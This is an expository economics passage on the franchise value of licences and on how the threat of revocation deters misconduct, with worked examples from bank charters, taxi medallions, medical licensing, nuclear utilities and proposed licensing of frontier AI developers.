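# Franchise value and rent-seeking in licensing regimes for high-risk technologies

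## What a licence is worth and who gains from it

A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Banks, airlines, nuclear power stations, casinos, telephone companies and taxi owners all need one. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed licences for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A licence often earns its holder more than it costs. That surplus can work as a safeguard, because a company with a valuable licence has something to lose by behaving badly. It can also be a privilege that comes at the expense of customers and the rivals the licence keeps out, which makes the licence worth lobbying or bribing for. Whether the surplus is mainly a safeguard or mainly a privilege depends on its source and on what could take it away.

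### Why governments license in advance

Most activities need no licence. People who are harmed can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives others a reason to take care. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) named four things that decide whether lawsuits or advance rules control a risk better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about it, whether those parties could pay for all the harm they might do, whether they might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. His model in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) showed that using both is generally best, since regulators lack perfect information and lawsuits miss some of the harm. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argued that advance rules can also bring firms into a market, because the risk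 of a mistaken verdict deters firms from useful work and a safety standard can shield those that comply from suits.

With hazardous technologies, the most pressing problem is usually that a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 and will treat the accident exactly like one that costs $30,000. His second example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

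Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *ℓ* the loss if one happens and *y* the firm's assets. The socially optimal *x* minimises *x + p(x)ℓ*. If *y* is smaller than *ℓ*, a risk-neutral firm that must pay for every accident it causes will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead, because it can lose only its assets, and so it will take too little care. Suppose an accident would cost $2 billion and a $5 million safety system would cut its probability by half a percentage point. The system would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would save a utility with $100 million in assets only $500,000 in expected liability, so the utility will not buy it. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, but a firm with low enough assets will still take too little care.

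Shavell found a shortcoming in each possible remedy. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but otherwise may make those customers more careless. Minimum-asset rules shut out some firms that ought to operate. The core of most licences is a set of safety rules that a firm must satisfy before it may start. These rules deal with carelessness directly, but only as well as the regulator can write them. They also leave too many firms in the business, because a firm that follows them still does not pay for the harm it can be expected to cause.

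How far this applies to AI companies is debatable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) asks which of them could survive a liability of $20 billion, which Trout took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, many of the start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might or might not be able to raise the money. Trout did not find judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem, which carries some weight because he works for an AI insurance company. His figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and the company projected that its yearly revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025. Because finances were changing so quickly, he expected the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not at all.

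Trout also objects that the standard model counts only the assets a firm holds today. It leaves out future profits and the privileges, such as a licence, that a firm would lose in bankruptcy. If the utility had a licence worth $1 billion, and an accident were sure to cost it both the licence and its assets, it would have $1.1 billion at stake. The $5 million safety system would then save it $5.5 million, so the utility would buy it.

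### Where the value comes from

Franchise value is the present value of the profits a holder expects from keeping its licence, beyond what its assets and staff could earn elsewhere. In banking it is usually called charter value. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York article *Banks with Something to Lose*, count as profit only what remains after all costs, including the cost of capital. They separate the value that comes from a protected market from the value a bank creates for itself.

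Scarcity is the obvious source of a licence's value. Before the 1970s, American law in effect stopped bank holding companies from crossing state lines, and about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their borders. A bank in such a state had fewer competitors and so could charge more. Scarcity rent is the part of franchise value that exists only because others are kept out.

A bank can also gain franchise value without regulators keeping competitors out. It may have lower costs than other banks, a good reputation, or a relationship in which it and its customers have come to know each other well. Demsetz and colleagues imagine a "FirstRisk Bank" with little capital and little to lose, which lends to a risky technology start-up. The start-up becomes the leader of its industry, and the bank gains franchise value because it now understands a profitable customer better than any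 rival does.

The last source of a licence's value is sunk investment. A nuclear reactor is expensive and has only one use, so losing the operating licence would wipe out most of the owner's investment, even if that investment earned no more than a normal return.

Suppose a licence yields $100 million a year above normal returns, indefinitely, and investors discount future money at 10 per cent a year. The licence is then worth $100 million divided by 0.10, or $1 billion. That value depends heavily on whether the extra profit lasts. If the licence runs out after ten years, it is worth about $610 million. If the extra profit instead shrinks by a tenth each year, as it might in a fast-moving technology, the licence is worth $500 million.

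Suppose that open entry would compete away $60 million of the yearly $100 million, and that the other $40 million comes from skill. Scarcity rent then accounts for $600 million of the licence's $1 billion value. Revoking the licence would cost its holder the full $1 billion, while opening the market would cost it only $600 million. The holder therefore has more to fear from revocation than from competition, and would still have $400 million to protect if the government opened the market.

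### Capped licences, qualification licences and approvals

The scarcity a licence creates depends first on whether the government limits how many it issues. A government issues capped licences in a fixed quantity and can refuse applicants who are able to do the work. A qualification licence is open to every applicant who meets the stated conditions, so in principle it creates no scarcity.

In practice, licence conditions can limit the number of operators as a cap would. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that minimum asset requirements may keep out parties with few assets who ought to take part. Shavell gave the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily pay for the expected harm.

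Heavy fixed costs of compliance have a similar effect. Suppose equally good firms share a profit of $300 million a year before compliance costs. If compliance costs each firm $20 million a year whatever its size, the market has room for fifteen firms. If it costs $80 million, three firms can each take $100 million and keep $20 million, but a fourth would reduce every share to $75 million and lose money, so it stays out. Each of the three incumbents then holds a scarcity rent worth about $200 million, discounted at 10 per cent, even though the regulator never turned anyone down. The example holds the $300 million constant, though in a real market new entrants would probably shrink it. Unlike the rent from a cap on licences, this rent has a ceiling, because a fourth firm can afford to enter if the incumbents' profits grow large enough.

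Opponents of AI licensing put the point more strongly. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) warns that licensing could create an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many would-be entrants and entrench incumbents. This was a prediction, since no such regime existed when the article appeared, and whether it holds depends on how large the fixed costs of compliance are relative to the cost of building the product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI models, puts the cost of training each of the most capable models at over $100 million. Where entry is already that expensive, a compliance bill of a few million dollars would exclude hardly anyone.

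*Certified Safe* concerns approvals, which let one product or plant go into use, rather than licences, which let a firm operate. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves aircraft designs. The manufacturer and the agency agree on ground and flight tests, and once the results satisfy the agency, the manufacturer may build and sell that design. The Food and Drug Administration does much the same for medicines. A drug company that loses one of its twenty approvals still has nineteen products to sell, whereas a bank that loses its charter can no longer operate as a bank.

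AI proposals tend to blur this distinction. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes licences that could cover developing frontier models, deploying each new one, or both. The scheme in *Certified Safe* would require authorisation before a large training run and then certification before release. For a company that earns most of its revenue from one model, a refusal at either point might hurt almost as much as losing a licence for the whole firm.

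### How to observe the value

Where holders can sell their licences, the resale price is the natural measure of what a licence is worth. New York's taxi medallions are a well-documented case. In 1937 the city sold about 12,000 metal plates for $10 each and made it illegal to run a taxi without one (Rosenthal 2019, *New York Times*). It then issued no new ones for almost 60 years. The price of a medallion reached $100,000 in 1985, $200,000 in 1997 and more than $1 million by 2014. Within three years it had dropped to $241,000 as passengers moved to Uber and Lyft, according to Business Insider's *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have lost*.

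Franchise value explains only part of that peak. Between 2002 and 2014 the price rose fivefold while drivers' incomes barely changed, and Rosenthal traced much of the rise to reckless lending. He describes Mohammed Hoque, who bought a medallion for $1 million in 2014. Driving for a fleet six days a week, Hoque had brought home $100 on a good day, or about $31,000 a year. As an owner he could earn $6,400 a month, or about $77,000 a year. The medallion therefore added some $46,000 a year. Discounted at 10 per cent, that income is worth about $460,000, less than half of what he paid. At 5 per cent it would be worth about $920,000, so a buyer who could borrow cheaply and did not foresee Uber could have convinced himself that the price was fair. One driver's earnings are weak evidence, but the calculation shows how much a resale price depends on credit and on guesses about the future.

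Before anyone has held a licence, auction bids should show what applicants expect it to earn. But the winner is often the bidder with the most optimistic forecast, and some bidders have other reasons to bid high. Evgeny Freidman, who owned a large fleet of New York taxis, said that he deliberately overpaid at city auctions because the higher price would raise the value of the medallions he already had.

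Nobody sells a bank charter or a reactor licence on a street corner, so for most licensed firms economists work from the stock market. Demsetz and colleagues compare what a company is worth with what it would cost to rebuild:

*Q = (E + L) / (A − goodwill)*

Here *E* is the market value of the shares, *L* the book value of the liabilities and *A* the book value of the assets. Goodwill is the premium over book value that the company paid for past acquisitions. A bank with a market value of $520 million and a replacement cost of $500 million has a *Q* of 1.04 and a franchise value of $20 million. The ratio works only for companies with traded shares, and it doesn't separate value due to scarcity from value due to skill, which matters when deciding whether to let competitors in. It also misses sunk investment. A reactor worth exactly what it would cost to rebuild has a *Q* of 1, and so no franchise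 value, even though its owner could lose the money invested in it.

### Who gains, and what to expect of them

The people who hold a valuable licence are often not the ones who gained from it. Tullock (1975) explained why in *The Transitional Gains Trap*. When a government creates a protected position, the first holders get a windfall. Later holders pay for the future advantage in the purchase price, so they earn only a normal return but would lose heavily if the government ended the scheme. Hoque did worse than that, because his loan payments took $5,000 of the $6,400 a month and left him with less than he had made driving someone else's cab. If the government auctions the licences at the start, it collects the windfall itself.

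Tullock's trap makes a bad scheme hard to abolish, because its defenders include people who never profited from it. Licence holders still have an incentive to follow the rules, since a buyer who paid $1 billion for a licence has as much to lose from revocation as a first holder who got it free. Borrowing can weaken this incentive. By 2013 many taxi medallion buyers were putting no money down, and when such a buyer goes bankrupt, the lender bears part of the loss.

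Holders of a valuable licence should behave better in order to keep it. Demsetz and colleagues expect banks with high franchise value to hold more capital than the rules require, spread their loans more widely and use derivatives for hedging rather than speculation. The strength of this effect will depend on how likely the regulator is to detect misconduct and revoke the licence.

Contenders will also spend resources to get a licence and to keep rivals from getting one. Economists call this rent-seeking, because the resources go towards obtaining or protecting a rent instead of producing something. An applicant with one chance in four of winning a $1 billion licence could rationally spend up to $250 million on the attempt, and most of that might go on lawyers, lobbyists or bribes. Sometimes the spending leads to regulatory capture, in which the regulator favours the interests of the firms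 it regulates over the public's. A captured regulator is unlikely to revoke a licence, so rent-seeking can undo the good conduct that the licence's value was supposed to encourage.

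## How the threat of losing a licence can deter misconduct

A licence holder tempted to misbehave can weigh what it would gain now against what it would lose if the regulator caught it and revoked its licence. Economists analysed this trade-off for corruptible officials and cheating sellers before they built detailed models of it for banks.

### Officials, sellers and doctors

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government could stop its enforcement officers from taking bribes. One of their answers was to monitor officers and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job would also mean losing the extra pay.

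A two-year example shows how much extra pay that might take. Suppose an inspector can take a $1,000 bribe each year and values next year's dollar at 90 cents. The government catches one bribe-taker in ten, who keeps the bribe but loses the job and that year's pay. In the inspector's last year, only that year's pay is at stake, so the job must pay $10,000 more than the inspector could earn elsewhere. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 then offsets the bribe. A year earlier, the inspector also has next year's extra $10,000 to lose, which is worth $9,000 today, so $1,000 of extra pay is enough that year. Most of the extra pay therefore comes at the end of the career, as a pension does.

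Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied similar reasoning to firms that face no court or regulator. Their customers cannot judge a product before buying it, but they all abandon a firm that sells shoddy goods. This threat does not deter cheating if the price only just covers costs, because the firm then loses no profit when customers leave. The price has to exceed the costs that the firm could recover by closing down, and by enough that the profits it would forgo are worth more than the one-off saving from cheating. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

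Other firms will want a share of those profits. They can't win customers by cutting prices, since customers would take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Instead they spend money on things like shop signs and advertising, which would be worthless if the customers left. This spending rises until a newcomer can expect only a normal return. A firm that has made this investment still stands to lose it, much like the owner of a nuclear reactor, so deterrence does not always require a lasting excess profit. Klein and Leffler add that regulators may need firms to have a similar stake to enforce quality standards, and that entry restrictions, minimum prices and forfeitable bonds are ways to create one.

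*Physician Licensure* (Svorny, 1987) considers whether the extra income doctors earn from entry restrictions acts as a bond, which they forfeit if they lose their licences. The more common explanation for the restrictions is that doctors want to enrich themselves. Svorny tested the two explanations by comparing licensing restrictions with the amount of medical care people consumed in different states. Patients should have bought more care in states with stricter rules if the restrictions mainly made doctors more trustworthy, and less if they mainly raised prices. She concluded that in the mid-1960s the interests of organised medicine had prevailed over those of consumers. Fear of losing their licences may still have made doctors behave better, but in that case patients probably paid too much for the improvement.

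### The deterrence condition

Let *V* be what the licence will be worth to its holder at the start of next year, and let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next year. Let *q* be the revocation probability, the chance that an act of misconduct is detected and leads to the loss of the licence. Let *g* be the one-off gain from the misconduct.

A holder that behaves can look forward to a licence worth *dV* today. A holder that misbehaves gains *g* at once and keeps the licence with probability 1 − *q*. It does at least as well by behaving if

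*dV ≥ g + d(1 − q)V*

Subtracting *d(1 − q)V* from both sides gives the deterrence condition:

*g ≤ dqV*

If the licence is worth $1 billion, the revocation probability is 5 per cent and the discount factor is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $45 million. The threat then deters only misconduct that would gain the holder $45 million or less.

The condition is the same for a firm that plans to cheat every year until the regulator stops it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a licence that earns an honest firm $100 million a year is worth $1 billion. A firm that cheats for another $45 million a year earns $145 million, but has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its licence and all later profits. The present value of its expected profits is $145 million divided by 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or $1 billion, the same as an honest firm's.

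This version leaves out fines and lawsuits, which add to the expected loss up to the amount the firm can pay. It also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral. Under these assumptions, raising the revocation probability, *q*, deters misconduct as much as raising the value of the licence, *V*, by the same proportion. A government that wants to deter gains of up to $90 million can double the value of the licence to $2 billion, perhaps by keeping competitors out, or double the revocation probability to 10 per cent. Better enforcement costs money, but it does not make customers pay higher prices.

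### The choice between prudence and gambling

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that can invest its deposits in a prudent asset or a gambling asset. The prudent asset pays a guaranteed return *α*. The gambling asset pays a higher return *γ* with probability *θ*, and a low return *β* otherwise. On average the gamble pays less than the prudent asset, so society would be better off without it. It can still attract the bank's owners, because they keep the winnings and leave most of the losses to the government, which insures the deposits. At the end of each period the regulator inspects the bank and closes it if it cannot repay its depositors.

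The gamble fails with probability 1 − *θ*, which takes the place of *q*. Let *π_P* be the bank's expected profit in one period from prudent investment and *π_G* its expected profit from gambling. If *V_P* is the value of a bank that always invests prudently, the no-gambling condition is

*π_G − π_P ≤ d(1 − θ)V_P*

Suppose that for every $100 of deposits, the prudent asset returns $106, while the gamble returns $110 four times out of five and $50 otherwise, an average of $98. If the bank owes its depositors $104, it earns $2 by investing prudently. By gambling, it earns $6 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of $4.80, so gambling earns it $2.80 more in one period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bank earning $2 a period is worth $20. If the bank loses its licence when the gamble fails, the expected loss from gambling is 0.9 × 0.2 × $20, or $3.60. This exceeds the $2.80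 gain, so the bank invests prudently.

If competition for deposits pushes the bank's payment to depositors up to $105, prudent profit falls to $1 and the franchise value falls to $10. Gambling earns $4 on average, which is $3 more than prudent profit, while the expected loss is only $1.80. The bank therefore gambles, even though neither asset has changed. This is why Hellmann and colleagues argue that financial liberalisation can make banks less safe.

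The standard remedy is a capital requirement, which makes the owners invest some of their own money alongside the deposits. Suppose they must put in $10 for every $100 of deposits, they could have earned 10 per cent on that money elsewhere, and depositors again receive $104. Investing the $110 prudently returns $116.60, which leaves a profit of $1.60 after subtracting the depositors' $104 and the $11 the owners could have had elsewhere. A successful gamble returns $121, which leaves the owners $17 after paying depositors. Allowing for failed gambles, the owners receive $13.60 on average, a profit of $2.60 after subtracting the same $11. The gain from gambling has fallen from $2.80 to $1 because the owners' own money is now at risk. Hellmann and colleagues call this the capital-at-risk effect.

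But the bank has also become less profitable. Its franchise value has fallen from $20 to $16, which reduces the expected loss from gambling from $3.60 to $2.88. This reduction is the franchise-value effect. Here the requirement still helps on balance, since the expected loss now exceeds the gain by $1.88 rather than 80 cents. If the owners could have earned 20 per cent elsewhere, however, prudent profit would be only 60 cents and the franchise value $6. The expected loss would then be $1.08, just 8 cents more than the $1 gain, so the requirement would have brought the bank closer to gambling.

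A 20 per cent cost of capital is high, but Hellmann and colleagues show that a lower one can have the same result if the owners are patient enough, because patient owners care more about the future profits that the requirement takes away. The problem grows when all banks have to raise capital at once, because that drives up its price. Even so, a high enough requirement always stops the gambling in the model, but at an unnecessarily high cost.

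Hellmann and colleagues would combine a lower capital requirement with a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects franchise value directly. Restricting entry is less precise, because each bank can still bid for its rivals' deposits, and a bank that intends to gamble has the most to gain from bidding. They concede that American deposit-rate ceilings worked badly. Banks competed by opening branches and giving away toasters, and after the 1973 oil shock inflation exceeded the ceiling, so savers moved their money elsewhere.

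*Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Suarez, 1994) models a bank that loses its charter whenever its debts exceed its assets. The bank's value is its expected profit this period plus the probability that it survives times the discounted value of continuing to operate. Under perfect competition that value is zero, so the closure rule does not affect the bank's behaviour, however strictly the regulator applies it.

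Suarez also found that banks switch abruptly between safe and risky behaviour. In the example without capital, the bank stays prudent until its payment to depositors passes $104.40 and then gambles. Weaker market power, looser regulation or a higher interest rate could each trigger the switch, and Suarez suggested that an accumulation of small changes might explain why so many American banks got into trouble so suddenly in the 1980s. If he is right, franchise values could erode for years without any change in conduct, so a regulator would be wrong to treat steady conduct as evidence of safety.

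### Where the threat fails

The simplest way for the threat to fail is weak detection. A regulator that detects half of all violations and revokes the licence in one detected case out of ten has a revocation probability of 5 per cent. If it detects only one violation in twenty, the probability falls to half a per cent, and a $1 billion licence deters gains of no more than $4.5 million. Delay also weakens the threat. If revocation takes five years instead of one, the discount factor of 0.9 applies five times, and the threshold at a 5 per cent probability falls from $45 million to about $30 million. Hellmann and colleagues assume that the regulator sees every bank's true condition at the end of each period, so this difficulty does not arise in their model. Real supervisors sometimes leave open insolvent "zombie" banks, which hope that a lucky gamble will save them.

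A regulator may also catch a firm breaking the rules but be unwilling to close it. Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, note that governments will pay large amounts to rescue a bank rather than liquidate it, which suggests that they expect its failure to hurt many other people. Such a firm has good reason to expect leniency. Issuing fewer licences can make this problem worse, because each holder becomes harder to replace. Suppose three firms hold licences worth $1 billion each, and the regulator is so reluctant to lose one of them that the revocation probability is only 5 per cent. The threat would then deter gains of up to $45 million. With ten firms, a licence might be worth just $300 million. But if the regulator could more easily do without any one of them, and the revocation probability rose to 20 per cent, the threat would deter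 gains of up to $54 million.

Regulators can avoid part of this dilemma by removing the owners while keeping the business open. Bank supervisors sometimes transfer a failed bank's charter to a new owner. Suarez treats this as equivalent to closure because the old shareholders lose the charter either way.

The threat is also weaker against a firm that is likely to fail anyway. If a holder has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving the year even when it behaves, it has only 30 per cent as much to lose, and the $45 million threshold drops to $13.5 million. Misconduct may even be its best hope of survival. A bank might have a 5 per cent chance of surviving if it invests prudently and a 20 per cent chance if it gambles. If surviving would leave it with a charter worth $1 billion, the gamble adds 0.9 × 0.15 × $1 billion, or $135 million, to the expected value of its future, and a more valuable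 charter would give it a stronger reason to gamble.

When a bank fails, its shareholders lose the charter but leave the deposit insurer to cover the shortfall. Park and Peristiani argue in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators* that shareholders therefore gain from risking failure only if the expected shortfall is larger than the charter value. They estimated that, for American bank holding companies between 1986 and 1992, extra risk began to benefit shareholders at an annual failure probability of about 17 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of the companies exceeded that level, so the estimate implies a severe problem confined to a few firms.

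A licence holder about to leave the business has little to lose. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will close, customers expect it to cheat at the end and refuse to pay extra for quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to protect in the period before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first sale. An uncertain closing date can prevent this. Being able to sell the licence also helps, because an owner who misbehaves before the sale risks losing the proceeds.

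Becker and Stigler's officer and the licensed doctor both lose their own income if they are caught, but in a company, the person who decides to break the rules may bear only a small part of the loss. A chief executive who owns 1 per cent of the firm with the $1 billion licence bears $450,000 of the $45 million expected loss. A $500,000 bonus would outweigh that, leaving aside the executive's own job. Hellmann and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which managers "loot" a bank through fraudulent loans to insiders even though this may bankrupt it. Shareholders have good reason to stop them, and Park and Peristiani conclude that shareholders are mostly a source of discipline on bad managers, but they can restrain only the misconduct they can see.

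Making the licence more valuable may not help if it also makes misconduct more profitable. Suppose the gain from misconduct, *g*, is always a fixed fraction *a* of the licence's value. Substituting *aV* for *g* gives *aV ≤ dqV*, and *V* cancels out, leaving *a ≤ dq*. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a revocation probability of 5 per cent, the threat deters misconduct only if the gain is no more than 4.5 per cent of the licence's value, whatever the licence is worth.

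A version of this problem arises in Klein and Leffler's theory, because a cheating firm collects the higher price on its shoddy goods and may sell more of them before its customers find out. A high enough price still deters cheating in most markets, since an honest firm collects it every period and a cheat only once. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a high price fails only if a cheating firm can expand its output by more than twenty times what it would produce honestly. Klein and Leffler suggest this might happen with money, because a dishonest issuer can print it at almost no cost. This is one reason why governments usually supply it.

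A valuable licence can also make its holder complacent. In *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking* (Arping 2014), a bank that faces less competition has wider margins, so it is less likely to fail when its loans go bad. Because its licence is in less danger, the bank has less reason to lend carefully, and its loans may become riskier. Its overall chance of failure still falls in Arping's model, because the wider margins more than offset the riskier lending.

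### Private loss and public harm

The condition *g ≤ dqV* does not include the harm that misconduct does to other people. This can be an advantage, because a licence can deter misconduct even when it is worth far less than the harm. Suppose a firm could save $20 million by skipping a safety test, at an expected cost to the public of $10 billion. A $1 billion licence with a 5 per cent chance of revocation would deter the firm, because its expected loss would be $50 million, even though the licence is worth only a tenth of the harm. But if skipping the test saved $60 million, the same licence would not deter the firm, however large the harm.

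The condition also does not ensure that a firm takes enough care. A regulator can revoke a licence for skipping a required test, but much of safety consists of effort that no rule specifies. Shavell's model of a judgment-proof firm shows how such effort can fall short. Suppose that an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and that spending *x* million dollars on safety reduces its probability to 1/*x*. The best amount to spend is $100 million, which reduces the probability to 1 per cent. A firm with $100 million in assets and no licence to lose would spend only $10 million, leaving the probability at 10 per cent.

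If the firm also holds a licence worth $900 million in today's money, and is certain to lose both the licence and its assets in an accident, it has $1 billion at stake. It then spends about $32 million on safety, and the probability of an accident falls to about 3.2 per cent. The licence has removed most of the extra danger, but an accident is still more than three times as likely as it should be. In other cases the licence might make the firm too careful. If an accident would do only $50 million of harm but the firm would still lose its $1 billion stake, it would overspend on safety or give up useful work.

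Svorny's *Beyond Medical Licensure* quotes James Cooper and William Kovacic of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thought doctors and lawyers were unlikely to bear the full costs of their mistakes. Matutes and Vives make the same assumption about banks, whose failures can disrupt payments and spread to other banks. In their model, banks offer depositors excessive rates when competition is intense and the social cost of failure is high. This can happen even when the deposit insurer charges each bank according to its risk. Matutes and Vives find that when depositors cannot observe how a bank invests, regulators may need to combine limits on deposit rates with direct restrictions on the assets a bank may hold.

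## Bank charters: does protection from competition reduce risk-taking?

Banking has provided more direct tests than any other licensed industry of whether firms with more to lose take fewer risks. American regulators sheltered banks from competition for decades and then exposed them to it, and the banks' published accounts show how they responded. On the whole, banks with valuable charters take fewer risks. It is harder to show that protection from competition makes them careful, because a well-run bank can be both profitable and safe however many rivals it has.

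### Deposit insurance and the temptation to gamble

Without insurance, depositors have to care what their bank does with their money. The gamble described earlier returns $110 on every $100 of deposits four times out of five, and $50 otherwise. Depositors who knew about it and wanted $104 back on average would need $117.50 each time it succeeded, to make up for the times it failed. The gamble pays at most $110, so they would take their money elsewhere.

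If the government insures the deposits, depositors will accept a flat $104 without asking how the bank invests. The owners keep $6 when the gamble succeeds. When it fails, the insurer pays the missing $54, so its expected cost is $10.80. An insurer that charged the bank $10.80 for this risk would stop the gamble, because the owners expect to gain only $4.80 from it. But American deposit insurance originally charged safe and risky banks the same rate. Congress introduced risk-based premiums in 1991, although Furlong and Kwan (2005) warn in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* that the difficulty of measuring bank risk greatly undermines them.

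Economists compare the guarantee to a put option, which is a right to sell something at a fixed price. When a bank fails, its owners in effect hand its assets to the insurer, which takes over its debts. This right is worth more when the value of the assets varies more, so it gives owners a reason to take risks, while franchise value encourages caution.

### Safe banks or well-run banks?

Federal deposit insurance appeared to work well for most of its first fifty years. Then, in the 1980s, American banks failed at an average rate of almost 100 a year, the highest in half a century. Deposit insurance had tempted banks to take more risk since the 1930s, so that temptation alone could not explain why failures rose so much later.

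Deregulation and non-bank rivals increased competition and eroded bank charter values between the 1950s and the 1970s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that banks with less to lose then bought riskier assets and reduced their capital.

Keeley measured charter value by *Q*, the ratio of market value to book value. He measured risk by the ratio of capital to assets, with capital valued at market prices, and by the interest rate a company paid on large certificates of deposit. Insurance does not fully cover deposits of that size, so buyers demand a higher rate from a bank they think might fail. Companies with a higher *Q* held more capital and paid lower rates, as his explanation predicts.

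The result for capital is partly arithmetic, because a higher share price raises both *Q* and the capital ratio. Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of $100 million and owes $94 million. If its shares are worth $6 million, its *Q* is 1.00 and its capital ratio is 6 per cent. If investors grow more optimistic and the shares rise to $8 million, *Q* rises to 1.02 and the capital ratio to 7.8 per cent, although the bank has changed nothing. The interest rate on certificates of deposit avoids this problem, but causation could run the other way, since a safer bank borrows at lower rates, which raises its profits and therefore its *Q*.

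Demsetz and colleagues repeated the exercise with 938 yearly observations of more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They measured risk by how much a company's share price moved from week to week. A company whose franchise value equalled 5 per cent of its assets was about 18 per cent less risky than a similar company with none. It held more capital and spread its lending across more types of loan, but it did not lend less or avoid business borrowers. About four-fifths of the link between franchise value and risk remained after they allowed for differences in capital.

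Demsetz and colleagues found that banks with more franchise value took less of both the risks peculiar to one bank and the risks that banks share, by similar amounts. A valuable franchise might have discouraged only the first kind, because the government is more likely to rescue banks when many get into trouble together, which gives each bank less reason to avoid shared risks.

Good management is the obvious alternative explanation for these results. Demsetz and colleagues partly addressed it by comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in quality between companies. A one-point rise in franchise value was still associated with a fall in risk of about 2.9 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in their main estimate. But a company that hired better managers could still have become both more profitable and safer. Demsetz and colleagues also found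 that market concentration could not account for the link between franchise value and risk. Their study is therefore good evidence that banks with something to lose are careful, but much weaker evidence that a regulator can make banks careful by keeping competitors out.

Another difficulty, described in Gan's *Banking market structure and financial stability* (2004), is that share prices tend to become more volatile after they fall, so a low *Q* and a high measured risk can appear together without any decision by the bank to take more risk. Demsetz and colleagues measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk over the following months, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Gan also cites studies in which the link between franchise value and risk held in some periods but not others, and one by Gorton and Rosen (1995) in which the choices of well-capitalised banks did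 not fit the franchise-value explanation.

### Tests of protection itself

A better test would compare banks that face different levels of competition but are equally well managed. Gan looked for one among Texas thrifts, savings institutions that specialise in home loans. Thrifts competed locally, so the number in a town is a reasonable measure of competition. They also suffered a severe shock they had not caused. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, a new federal tax law made property less attractive to investors, and by the end of 1987 house prices in Houston were more than 30 per cent below their 1984 level.

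Gan first checked that competition reduced franchise value, using 1984 profit as a proxy for franchise value. The estimates imply that if a second thrift entered a city with only one, yearly profit would fall by about 0.7 per cent of assets, a large effect given that the average city thrift earned 0.22 per cent. The number of rivals helped to predict a city thrift's profit, but the thrift's own past profit did not, which suggests that protection mattered more than good management. However, all the factors Gan measured together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in profit among city thrifts.

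The crash wiped out thrifts' current profits, so their remaining franchise value lay in future profits. In theory, a thrift in that position should either become as safe as it can, if it has a good future to protect, or gamble on recovery. Gan tracked two signs of gambling. One was direct investment in property, where a thrift might put $1,000 into a developer's project and then lend the project far more. The other was brokered deposits, large sums that brokers collect from investors across the country and that thrifts attracted with high interest rates.

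Between 1984 and 1987, the average Texas thrift raised its direct property investment from 0.96 to 2.28 per cent of assets, and its brokered deposits from 3.96 to 7.68 per cent. Thrifts elsewhere in the United States hardly changed. The Texas thrifts also came to differ more from one another, and those with fewer local rivals were more likely to cut back. Among the city thrifts that survived, a thrift whose predicted profit was higher by 0.36 per cent of assets, a fairly typical difference, was about 12 percentage points less likely to increase its direct property investment. In rural areas, which the crash seems largely to have spared, predicted profit had no detectable effect.

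The results have limits. Gan found that the link between franchise value and risk was stronger in the crisis years than in other years, but found no significant link between franchise value and the overall level of risk. Franchise value also did not predict which thrifts failed, which Gan attributes to regulators letting insolvent ones stay open. Cities with many thrifts may also have seen more speculative building before the crash, and Gan's controls for local income and population would only partly capture this.

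A nineteenth-century banking law happens to allow a cleaner comparison. Between the Civil War and the founding of the Federal Reserve, opening a national bank required $50,000 in capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. If the census found that a town had grown from 5,900 people to 6,100, the capital needed to open a new bank there doubled, although the town had hardly changed. Existing banks did not have to raise more capital.

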